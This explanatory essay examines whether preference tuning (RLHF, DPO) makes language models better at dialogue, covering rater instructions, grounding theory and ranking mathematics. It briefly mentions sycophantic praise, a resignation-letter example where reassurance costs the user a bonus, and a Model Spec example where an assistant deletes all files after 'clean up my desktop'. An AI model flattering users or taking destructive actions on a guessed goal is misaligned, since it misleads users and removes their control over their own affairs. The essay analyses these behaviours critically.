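# Does preference tuning make language models better at dialogue, and what does "helpful" mean when the target is human rankings?

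## What preference tuning is and what would count as dialogue

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers raise the probability of replies that a judge preferred and lower the probability of replies that the judge rejected. For chat assistants such as ChatGPT, it comes late in training, after the model has learned from a very large body of text. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). A person reads two or more replies to the same message and picks the better one, and developers use these judgments as a stand-in for helpfulness. But a person can like a reply without the conversation going any better for it, so whether preference tuning makes a model better at dialogue is a separate question.

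### From continuing text to answering

During pretraining, developers adjust a language model's parameters so that, given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The model can then continue the passage by predicting one token after another. If the passage is a question, an answer is a plausible continuation, but so is another question, as on an exam sheet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, justifies further training on the grounds that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

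A pretrained model can still hold a conversation of sorts. Skantze and Doğruöz (2023), in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, note that GPT-3, the starting model for InstructGPT, works as a chatbot with the right prompt. The prompt can be, for example, a transcript with the next speaker's line left blank.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes that stage-setting unnecessary. The model trains on example replies and learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the replies they thought right for about 13,000 prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but in this training text a request is always followed by an attempt to meet it. Not every developer includes this stage. The AI company Anthropic trained its model to behave as if it had a suitable prompt in front of it, then went straight to reinforcement learning (Bai, Jones and colleagues,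 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

SFT requires somebody to write a good reply. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that choosing the better of two existing replies is often easier. This is much of the practical case for preference tuning.

### How preference tuning works

In RLHF, developers first run the SFT model several times on the same prompt. The replies differ because the model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Raters then compare the replies. For InstructGPT, each rater ranked four to nine replies at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt, and the team did this for about 33,000 prompts.

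People cannot judge every reply that a model produces in training, so the developers next fit a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number. They train it to give the preferred reply a higher number than the other. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for their assistant of 175 billion, partly because larger ones proved unstable.

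In the optimisation stage that follows, the assistant generates a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make higher-scoring replies more likely. Humans don't rank replies at this stage, and the roughly 31,000 prompts OpenAI used for it had no labels. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the SFT model, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on.

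DPO does without the separate reward model. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that reliable reward models are hard to train and that a poor one can do great damage to the model that learns from it. Developers instead train the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies to the same prompt. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The updates are strongest for pairs that the assistant still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues show that, given a standard assumption about how preferences arise, this method pursues the same objective as RLHF. Their experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters and covered sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

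The choice between RLHF and DPO changes the training method much more than the goal. One practical difference that matters for later results is that DPO usually uses a fixed set of reply pairs, often a public dataset, and those replies may come from other models. The assistant then learns from comparisons between replies that it might rarely have produced itself.

### One reply or a whole conversation

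Judging or training is single-turn when it uses one reply alone and multi-turn when it uses a conversation of several exchanges. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was single-turn. Each episode ended after the model answered one prompt and received a reward for its reply. Conversation was also a small part of the comparison data. The contractors classified 8.4% of the prompts as chat and 45.6% as text generation.

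The Anthropic data look more like dialogue. Crowdworkers held open-ended text chats with a model, asking for help with whatever they liked. At each of the model's turns, they saw two possible replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. The setting is therefore multi-turn, and a rater could take everything said so far into account. But each judgment still concerns a single reply, and the rater makes it before seeing what the reply leads to. If one option is a question and the other a complete answer, the rater has to guess what the question is worth, because that depends largely on the exchange after it.

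### Preferences without people

In a good deal of current work, the "preferences" don't come from people, though the word suggests they do. By 2023, Rafailov and colleagues could already describe a line of research in which a language model labels the pairs of responses and people supply only a written rubric.

Language models can replace people at one or more steps in making preference data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) has the simplest version. It starts from 155,577 single-turn comparisons that people made on Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the replies of two models. It then makes a synthetic copy that keeps every prompt and both replies but replaces the human's vote with a language model's verdict. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) uses a dataset that copies the structure of Anthropic's human one, but one model writes the replies and a second,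 larger model picks the winner. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a model that generates the prompts, answers them and ranks its own answers.

All of these count as preference data, and training on any of them counts as preference tuning, so a result about preference tuning is not always a result about human rankings. If a model tuned on machine-labelled pairs starts asking fewer questions, the result directly shows the effect of what the judging model ranked higher. It applies to people only as far as they would have chosen the same replies, which needs checking on those pairs. Human and machine labels aren't fully independent either, since the judging model may itself have been trained on human rankings.

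In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues tuned a model on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset. They also examined models that other researchers had tuned on a mixture of human feedback, including Anthropic's.

### Common ground

Psychologists of language had studied what a good conversational partner does, beyond producing good replies, for decades before chat assistants appeared. Their central notion is common ground, which Clark (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Common Ground*, defines as everything that the members of a group know, believe, perceive or assume and also take themselves to have in common. If two people each happen to expect a meeting at the museum at noon, their beliefs match, but the meeting becomes part of their common ground only once each also believes that the other expects it and that both know this.

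*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) argues that a contribution to a conversation has two phases. One participant presents an utterance, and the partner accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The second phase matters because the listener may be distracted, mishear a word, or think of the wrong person. Many earlier theories of discourse left it out, assuming that a speaker adds to common ground simply by uttering the right sentence at the right time. For Clark and Schaefer, the contribution is complete when both participants believe that the partner has understood well enough for current purposes. They call this the grounding criterion, and the process of reaching it grounding.

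The standard "well enough for current purposes" varies with the purpose. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, observe that grounding differs between casual gossip and a call to directory assistance, where one wrong digit makes the phone number useless.

Grounding acts are the moves that build or check common ground. This invented exchange shows the ones that matter most here. Someone writes to a colleague, "Can you help me with the talk?" The colleague asks, "Do you mean the one on Friday?" He says yes, and she asks, "Who will be in the room?" He answers, "Mostly first-year students, and I've never taught any." She says, "I see," and lets him go on.

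"Do you mean the one on Friday?" is a clarifying question, used to check what the other person meant. "Who will be in the room?" is a follow-up question, used to ask for more once the last contribution is understood. "I see" is an acknowledgment. The two kinds of question are easy to confuse, and Shaikh and colleagues cite a test from Luciana Benotti and Patrick Blackburn, which is to put "O.K." in front. "O.K., who will be in the room?" sounds natural, but "O.K., do you mean the one on Friday?" sounds odd because "O.K." signals that the speaker has understood, and the question shows that they haven't.

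People can also ground an utterance without these acts, and usually do. In the British conversations that Clark and Schaefer studied, people mostly showed understanding by going on to the relevant next turn. When one speaker asks how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry and the other says about a hundred miles, the answer shows that she took the question to be about distance. If she had misunderstood, the first speaker could have said so and rephrased. An assistant that answers straight away is therefore not necessarily failing at grounding. Its answer reflects a guess at what the user meant, and the user can correct a wrong guess.

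People in conversation try to keep down the total work that both sides do, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. If a model guesses wrong about what the user is asking, a two-line answer is easy to correct. A two-page answer has to be read as well as corrected, when a clarifying question might have taken five words. But a question whose answer is already plain wastes a turn, and Shaikh and colleagues remark that an agent that always produced grounding acts would be irritating. The number of questions a model asks is therefore a poor measure by itself. Shaikh and colleagues also look at grounding agreement, which is how far a model's grounding acts fall at the same points as a human's would.

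It is unclear how far the theory applies to chatbots, if at all. Clark himself holds that they lack the biographies and community memberships from which people build common ground, and that users deal with them on the pretence that they are real but unusual agents. The measurements may still be useful for checking whether a model's text contains a clarifying question where one was due, but a transcript cannot establish mutual belief.

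### Three senses of "more dialogic"

A claim that training made a model "more dialogic" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the model takes conversational turns. It replies to a message and then stops, whereas a pretrained model might continue the user's text. SFT already produces most of this behavior.

A more demanding sense of dialogue is coordination, in which the model's replies help it and the user reach a shared understanding. The model can do this by asking when a request is unclear, acknowledging what the user has said, or answering in a way that makes a misreading easy to spot.

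The remaining sense is whether the whole conversation reaches the user's goal. Studies of chatbots have often removed that goal. Skantze and Doğruöz report that when crowdworkers chatted with Google's Meena chatbot without instructions about topic or purpose, almost every conversation was small talk. The same was true of pairs of humans whom Google connected at random and asked to talk about anything. Success in that setting is weak evidence that a chatbot can help someone plan a trip or reach a decision.

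A model can improve in one sense and get worse in another. Training it to give every message a complete, well-organised answer improves its turn-taking but may weaken coordination if some of those messages called for a question. Asking more questions might improve coordination but worsen the outcome, because users give up before they get help. A user who knows exactly what to ask for may reach the goal fastest with an assistant that never checks anything, even though its coordination is weak.

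The three senses also call for different evidence. A single reply is enough to show whether a model takes a turn. It can show an attempt at coordination, but it gives little evidence of whether the attempt worked. Judging the outcome requires the whole conversation and some knowledge of what the user wanted. Even a rating at the end may not be enough. The Alexa Prize, a contest for chatbots on Amazon's smart speakers, asked users to score each conversation from 1 to 5, which measures how they felt about it but not what they got done. Each study discussed below bears mainly on one of the three senses, and a gain in that sense does not establish a gain in the other two.

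## How developers defined "helpful" and what raters were told

Raters' choices can measure helpfulness only if raters and developers mean roughly the same thing by the word. For early assistants, the developers' written definition often differed considerably from the question raters answered.

### A definition and a one-line question

Much of the later work borrows its idea of helpfulness from Anthropic. Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They said a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as concisely and efficiently as possible, unless that would cause harm. It asks relevant follow-up questions when it needs more information. Ideally it also redirects ill-informed requests. If a user wants to build a website in assembly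 language, which is close to the processor's own instructions, the assistant might suggest a different approach.

The definition therefore included asking questions from the start. Askell and colleagues mention only follow-up questions, but getting a missing detail often means finding out what the user wants, so the definition seems to cover clarifying questions too.

An appendix to the same paper defines a helpful assistant more broadly, as one that always tries to do what is in people's best interests. This can conflict with answering the question as asked. Askell and colleagues leave open whether the assistant should ultimately serve people's preferences, the preferences they would have under ideal conditions, their wellbeing, or some ethical ranking of outcomes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) interprets the framework as based on human interests, with honesty mattering largely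 because it serves them.

Anthropic's raters saw a much shorter question on their screen and only had to choose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Bai and colleagues deliberately gave little further guidance when they collected their training data. They wanted to test training methods, so they mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They selected workers by spot-checking their writing rather than the quality of their choices, guessing that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions with the model would also be better judges.

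These workers had the advantage of having written the requests themselves, so they could tell whether a clarifying question from the model was sensible. But Anthropic had recruited them to come up with requests, and some of the needs were probably invented. Someone who has just made up a holiday has no budget for it, and may find a question about budget a nuisance. The workers also chose only between single replies, so their choices didn't measure whether the conversation as a whole helped.

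### Detailed instructions for other people's requests

For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead gave its contractors detailed instructions. Under these instructions, a helpful output follows the user's intention and helps the user solve their task. Examples include writing in clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it wrongly, and not rambling. Another example is asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing, and explaining what is confusing about it.

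This sets a higher bar for asking than Askell and colleagues did, who wanted a question whenever the model needed more information. "Write a polite email to my landlord" isn't confusing, but it doesn't give enough information for a useful email. OpenAI did tell raters that an output shouldn't make up facts about the user's situation, such as "I can't make it this time" in a reply to an invitation. But a model can avoid that by leaving a blank in the email, so the rule doesn't necessarily reward a question.

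The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published come from the final evaluations, and the wording may have been different during training because OpenAI kept revising it. Raters put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts in the comparison data used for training (26,584 of 33,207) and contractors wrote the rest, so these raters were usually judging a stranger's request. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who sees only the prompt may misjudge what the user intended. OpenAI asked the contractors to infer the intent as best they could, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

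Skipping very unclear prompts matters for dialogue because a clarifying question is most likely to win a comparison on those prompts, and this procedure leaves them out. Some ambiguous prompts did get through, as contractors marked about 8% of the comparison prompts they checked as ambiguous.

For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters choose the output they would rather receive if a customer assistant were trying to help them with the task. This mixes the rater's own preference, which stands in for the customer's, with the rater's idea of how a customer assistant should behave.

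In the final evaluations, raters also scored each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it followed the right instruction or gave harmful advice. None of the questions was about whether the model should have asked for more information first. OpenAI had dropped an earlier question about whether an output was "potentially harmful" because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the output. Raters also have to do some of this speculation when they judge whether a reply will help.

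### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind combined rankings with written rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions and cites evidence from the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) divides the goals "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 rules, each short enough for a rater to understand on its own. The helpfulness rules include answering the user's questions, staying on topic and not repeating oneself. The team chose information-seeking dialogue partly because success is easier to define there than in small talk, since one can ask whether the user got the information.

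Raters worked on Sparrow in two ways. In the first task, they read an unfinished dialogue and picked the best of several continuations. Nobody actually needed the help requested, because a model also generated the user's turns, and raters picked the best of those in the same way. In the second task, a rater talked to the model while trying to make it break one particular rule, and afterwards reported whether it had. Here the rater judged a whole conversation they had taken part in, but the judgment was about rule-breaking. Glaese and colleagues measured helpfulness by how often raters preferred Sparrow's replies, turn by turn.

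In studies at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, raters preferred the trained assistants to the baselines, which shows that training improved the assistants on the question raters were asked. But no one with a real need judged at the end of a conversation whether it had met that need.

### Written specifications since then

OpenAI now publishes a much longer account of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, first released in 2024. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that what "helpful and safe" means is extremely dependent on context and results from value-laden decisions. It argues that a more intelligent model would still need those decisions to be made, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make.

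To serve users' long-term interests, OpenAI commits to optimising replies for their benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. But it is wary of letting the model decide what is good for people. If a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write the plan, and a reply that dwells on the need for ethical justification violates the Spec. OpenAI argues that if its models used the company's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level.

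The Spec's defaults also include avoiding sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising users when they need correction. Users and developers can override these defaults within safety limits. In an earlier revision, shortly before GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI wrote that the assistant should act more like "a firm sounding board" than a sponge that doles out praise, The Decoder reported.

The October edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) treats misunderstanding a task as a risk in itself. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The reason to ask is the harm a wrong guess could do, whereas in the InstructGPT instructions it was confusing wording. This is closer to the idea from grounding research that how sure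 one needs to be depends on the purpose. But OpenAI also expects an assistant carrying out a task to fill in missing details by itself while limiting side effects, so when it should ask depends largely on what counts as appropriate.

OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't show how far written criteria have replaced human rankings in training. OpenAI leaves out the exact training recipe, notes that different behaviours often need different techniques, and usually aims the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. The company has also added a set of evaluations for measuring how well models follow the Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) present in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Developers could use such evaluations even on a model trained entirely on human rankings.

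Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, brings written principles into training. A model criticises and revises its own replies, then trains on the revisions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) welcome such methods because they make it more explicit that the target is a set of principles for assistance rather than preferences.

### Preferences, interests and roles

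"Helpful" has at least three meanings in these documents: giving users what they prefer now, serving their interests, or meeting the standards of a role, such as an assistant's. Anthropic's crowdworkers came closest to reporting the first, since they chose between replies to their own messages. The appendix by Askell and colleagues uses the second, and OpenAI's advice to imagine a customer assistant relies partly on the third.

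Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant's target should come from its role. They say people build preferences out of values and reasons, so preferences are not the most basic thing to aim at. Preferences can also be incomplete, differ between contexts and change over time. If someone's preferences change because she has learned something, an assistant can aim at what she would want if she knew more. But people also take up new ways of life and come to value different things, or adapt to bad circumstances, and this doesn't make their later preferences better informed than their earlier ones. An assistant that aims only at a person's current preferences risks manipulating those preferences.

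I think this worry is especially relevant to dialogue, where people often work out what they want by talking. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related point that preference methods fix their training signal when developers collect the comparisons, so the deployed model still reflects those comparisons as the user and the world change.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that when a rater decides which reply better follows the instructions, she is making a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment. She is judging how good each reply is as a reply to that request, which is different from saying that she wants it. On this view, RLHF already trains models towards standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and models learn an approximation of those standards from the so-called preferences.

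That description fits InstructGPT well, since its raters applied a list of criteria to other people's requests, and it fits Sparrow's rule judgments even better. It seems to fit the data from Bai and colleagues less well, because their workers had no such list and were choosing how their own conversations would continue.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning general-purpose assistants with the ideal of a good assistant, although they think society should decide collectively what that ideal contains. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person wants. When the person faces a hard choice, it helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know the better option or trying to optimise their life. It respects the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request itself, and it takes other people into account. On this view,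 an assistant has a reason to ask clarifying questions even when users would rather not answer them.

I think the best defence of using preferences is that somebody has to define a user's interests or an assistant's duties, and if the user doesn't, the assistant may override what she wants for her own good. Preferences also carry information that is hard to write down as rules. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalise. Tact is probably an example, since people can recognise a tactful reply without being able to define one.

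Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede a fair amount of this, and accept training on preferences for narrow tasks such as travel planning or maths homework, where people usually know how to weigh one consideration against another. A defender of preferences can also count only informed preferences and argue that most people, on reflection, would want an assistant that keeps to the standards of its role. The two sides would then recommend much the same behaviour.

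This defence works better for preferences in principle than for the rankings developers collected. The argument about who decides is about the user's own preferences, but InstructGPT's raters mostly weren't the users. The argument from informed preferences needs someone who knows the relevant facts, often including what happened after the reply, and a rater choosing between two replies usually doesn't know them. Preferences are a poor definition of what helps people, though they are good evidence about it.

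### One request, several replies

In an invented example, a woman pastes in her resignation letter and writes, "Fix the grammar and tell me I'm doing the right thing. I'm sending this tonight so I can open my bakery." In the letter, she gives her last day as 20 June and thanks the company for the annual bonus, which goes to everyone still on staff on 30 June.

If "helpful" means what the user prefers now, the assistant fixes the grammar in her letter and tells her she is right, as she asked. She would quite possibly choose this reply over one that raises doubts, but she then sends the letter and loses the bonus.

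If "helpful" means serving her interests, the assistant has to mention the date. But the bakery matters far more to her interests than the bonus does, so the assistant also needs a view on whether she should resign at all, and it has only one letter to go on. OpenAI observes that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, and that would clearly be true here. If the assistant still concludes that the bakery is a mistake, it has a reason to talk her out of it. Making her own decisions is plausibly one of her interests too, but counting it as one brings this meaning much closer to the role standard.

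Under the role standard, the assistant fixes the grammar, points out that her last day falls ten days before the bonus date, and asks whether she intended that. It doesn't assure her that she is doing the right thing, because it doesn't know whether she is. It doesn't argue against the bakery, though it could offer to go through the decision with her.

She would surely want to know the date, so a defender of informed preferences would agree about that. The reassurance is a harder case because running a bakery might change what she cares about, and then there may be no settled answer yet to what she would prefer if she knew more.

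It is hard to predict which reply the raters would have chosen. An InstructGPT contractor reading a stranger's letter might have thought the writer wanted a corrected letter and some encouragement, or might have marked the encouragement down as misleading. One of Anthropic's crowdworkers could have written the request and picked the reassuring reply with no bonus at stake.

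## What a ranking objective can and cannot express

Even if raters and developers agree completely on what "helpful" means, developers lose some of what the raters knew when they turn a record of winning and losing replies into a training signal.

A user writes, "Plan me a day in Cambridge." Among people who send this message, 60% mean the city in England and 40% mean the one in Massachusetts. The assistant can write a plan for the English city straight away, which is worth 1 to the people who meant England and 0 to the others. Or it can ask which Cambridge the user means and then write the right plan, which is worth 0.9 to everyone because it takes an extra exchange. Other replies are possible, such as writing both plans, but two are enough to begin with.

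### From votes to rewards

RLHF and DPO usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Rafailov and colleagues use it in this form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater who sees the prompt $x$ prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a score for how well reply $y$ answers $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability, and $e$ is about 2.718. If two replies have equal rewards, each wins half the time. With a gap of 1, the reply with the higher reward wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward would leave these probabilities the same.

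Nobody can observe these rewards, so developers estimate them by finding the values that make the raters' choices most probable. Suppose the raters wrote the Cambridge request themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote theirs, and know which city they meant. The 60% who meant the English city choose the English plan, because they value it at 1 and the question at 0.9. The other 40% value the plan at 0, so they choose the question, which they also value at 0.9. The reward gap that predicts this 60:40 vote is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the plan.

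### From rewards to replies

Developers then train the model to maximise its average reward minus the penalty for leaving the starting model. They measure the distance between the two models with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. The best possible model under this objective has a simple formula, which Rafailov and colleagues take as the starting point for DPO:

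$$p_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x) \cdot \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a small $\beta$ lets the model move further from the starting model. $\exp(z)$ means $e$ to the power of $z$. $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the results for all possible replies still have to be divided by their total to add up to 1. DPO rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, and the total cancels because Bradley-Terry depends only on the difference between two rewards.

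With two replies, the new odds under the formula are the old odds multiplied by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$. If the starting model is equally likely to write the English plan or to ask, the gap is $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, and $\beta$ is 0.1, then the multiplier is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The trained model therefore writes the English plan about 98% of the time.

But the plan is worth only 0.6 on average, since 40% of users get nothing from it, while asking is worth 0.9. Training improved the model on the ranking objective but lowered its average value to users from 0.75, when it did each half the time, to about 0.61.

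The 98% figure depends on the size of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model would keep the raters' proportions and write the plan 60% of the time. With no penalty, even a 51% majority would decide every reply, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They call the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences, "preference collapse", and they show that the penalty can fail to prevent it even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. The starting odds also matter, but a model that began by asking nine times out of ten would still end up writing the plan more than 85% of the time. These figures describe the model that best satisfies the objective, and developers can stop training before reaching it.

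### Order without intensity

The Cambridge raters already value the question correctly, so the result does not come from raters judging a question before they see what it leads to. That may well be a problem in practice, and Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that it is why assistants often guess at ambiguous requests.

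Letting annotators compare finished conversations wouldn't change their votes. The people who meant England would see the right plan immediately in one conversation and only after a question in the other, so they would choose the first. Those who meant Massachusetts would again choose the conversation with the question. The vote would still be 60:40, so the trained model would be the same.

Asking comes out ahead only if someone scores each conversation's outcome and averages the scores, which gives 0.9 for asking and 0.6 for answering. Zhang and colleagues set their training labels in roughly this way, by counting how many simulated users get the answer they expected.

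The vote doesn't show how much each person cares. Someone who meant England loses 0.1 if the assistant asks, and someone who meant Massachusetts loses 0.9 if it doesn't, but their votes count equally. If users were in a hurry and asking were worth only 0.5 to everyone, answering straight away would be better on average, and the raters would still vote 60:40. No training method could pick the better reply in both situations from the votes alone, no matter how many votes it had.

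Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, in general, comparisons cannot determine which reply is better on average. Their proof uses two populations of raters. In both, half the raters prefer one reply and half prefer the other, but the first half has the stronger preference in one population and the second half has it in the other. The two populations produce identical comparisons, even though a different reply is better on average in each.

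The same loss occurs between requests. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares a reply that corrects an obvious spelling error with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so Bradley-Terry would give the two improvements about the same reward gap. The gap measures how lopsided the vote was, but the formula for the trained model uses it as a measure of how much better the winning reply is.

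The Cambridge vote also depends on what the raters know. A rater judging a stranger's request might know only that 60% of people mean England. If she weighed both possibilities, she would choose the question, as would every other rater who reasoned that way. But a rater who had to infer the user's intent, as InstructGPT's contractors did, might settle on England and choose the plan. The plan could then win by more than 60:40.

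### When raters are inconsistent

So far, each rater has always chosen the reply worth more to them. Real people are less consistent, especially when two replies are almost equally good, and this can help the question win. Suppose the people who meant England only slightly prefer the plan and choose it three times out of four, while the people who meant Massachusetts always choose the question. The plan then gets 45% of the votes and loses. It wins only if the England group chooses it more than five times out of six, so the example works only if raters notice a difference of 0.1 fairly consistently.

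When a person only weakly prefers one response to another, their repeated choices between the two split more evenly. With many such choices from the same person, one could work out how strongly that person feels, but preference datasets typically contain a single comparison for each pair.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much information about the intensity of preferences remains when many people contribute a few choices each. They assume that each rater's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, with values from 0 to 1. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average value any language model could achieve to the average value the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

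Some distortion is unavoidable when each person makes one comparison, and it grows as raters become more consistent. If raters pick a reply worth 0.1 more about 73% of the time, the paper's formula gives an unavoidable worst case of about 5, meaning that for some populations any method might deliver only a fifth of the achievable average. When raters are very consistent, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as high, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with raters' consistency.

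These are worst cases, and typical ones may be much milder. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses RLHF with limits on the size of rewards and describes it as a "decent utilitarian aligner", meaning that it does reasonably well at maximising average value. Nika Haghtalab worked on both this paper and the original analysis. Another version of the paper concentrates on the mismatch between the replies in the training data and those the starting model tends to give, which is a particular concern for DPO on public datasets.

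### Pooling raters who differ

The reward model in the Cambridge example receives the prompt and the reply but no information about which city the rater meant. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the rater's identity, mood, and instructions. How much raters differ is a separate, empirical question.

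When developers fit one set of Bradley-Terry rewards to pooled choices, the rewards provably rank the replies by Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives candidates points for every rival they beat on each ballot. For replies, it amounts to the average share of comparisons that a reply wins against the others. The proof works because, at the best fit, each reply's total predicted wins must equal its actual wins. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the reply with the most wins gets the highest reward. The result assumes unlimited data and raters who compare every pair equally often.

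With two replies, the Borda count is a majority vote, but a third reply can change the result. Suppose the assistant can also say, "Start at a museum, then have lunch by the river." This reply suits either Cambridge, but it is so vague that it is worth only 0.2 to anyone.

| Reply | Worth to the 60% | Worth to the 40% | Average worth | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the English city | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
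| Question, then the right plan | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 70% |
| Vague suggestion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% |

The English plan beats each of the other replies 60:40. The question loses to the plan, but everyone prefers it to the vague suggestion, so it wins more comparisons overall than the plan does. The question's reward is now about 0.31 higher than the plan's. If the model starts with equal probabilities for the three replies and $\beta$ is still 0.1, the trained model asks the question about 95% of the time.

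Adding a third reply that almost nobody wants has changed the model from hardly ever asking a question to nearly always asking one. With a different third reply, the plan could have stayed ranked first. For example, the third reply could be a slightly shorter English plan with one added line about Massachusetts, worth 0.95 to the 60% and 0.1 to the others. The original plan would still win 60% of its comparisons, and the question only 40%. Whether a model learns to ask can therefore depend on which other replies the raters saw.

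The Borda count favoured the better reply in the table, but it won't always. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value reply A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Reply B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and reply C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average value, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 90% with C, for an average of 65%, while A averages 60%, so the pooled reward ranks B first.

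They also show that pooling is harmless, in that the pooled order matches the order by average value, if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, with a mild condition on that distribution's shape. This might describe raters who are a bit careless in the same way about everything. It describes clarifying questions poorly, because the value of a direct answer depends heavily on what the person meant, while the value of a clarifying question hardly does.

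The people who lose out can also be those with the most at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while low-income students lose information they badly need. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, so a rule that plays them down has some appeal.

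The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the table, someone who meant England and preferred the question to the vague suggestion could vote for the vague suggestion anyway, to make the English plan more likely to come first. If more than a third of the majority did this, the English plan would come first. Paid raters have little motive to try this, but people who care how a model behaves might.

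### One reply at a time

A reward for a single reply can include the value of what happens next, as the 0.9 for asking does, but that value depends on how well the model uses the user's answer. Suppose the assistant asks which Cambridge the user means and then gets the plan wrong half the time. Asking is then worth 0.45, less than the 0.6 for answering immediately. As the model gets better at using people's answers, its questions become more valuable, but the comparisons developers collected earlier don't reflect this.

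A clarifying question can also help much later. A user who has said she means Massachusetts won't have to repeat it when she asks about hotels. A rater comparing two replies would have to foresee the hotel question to credit the clarifying question for that.

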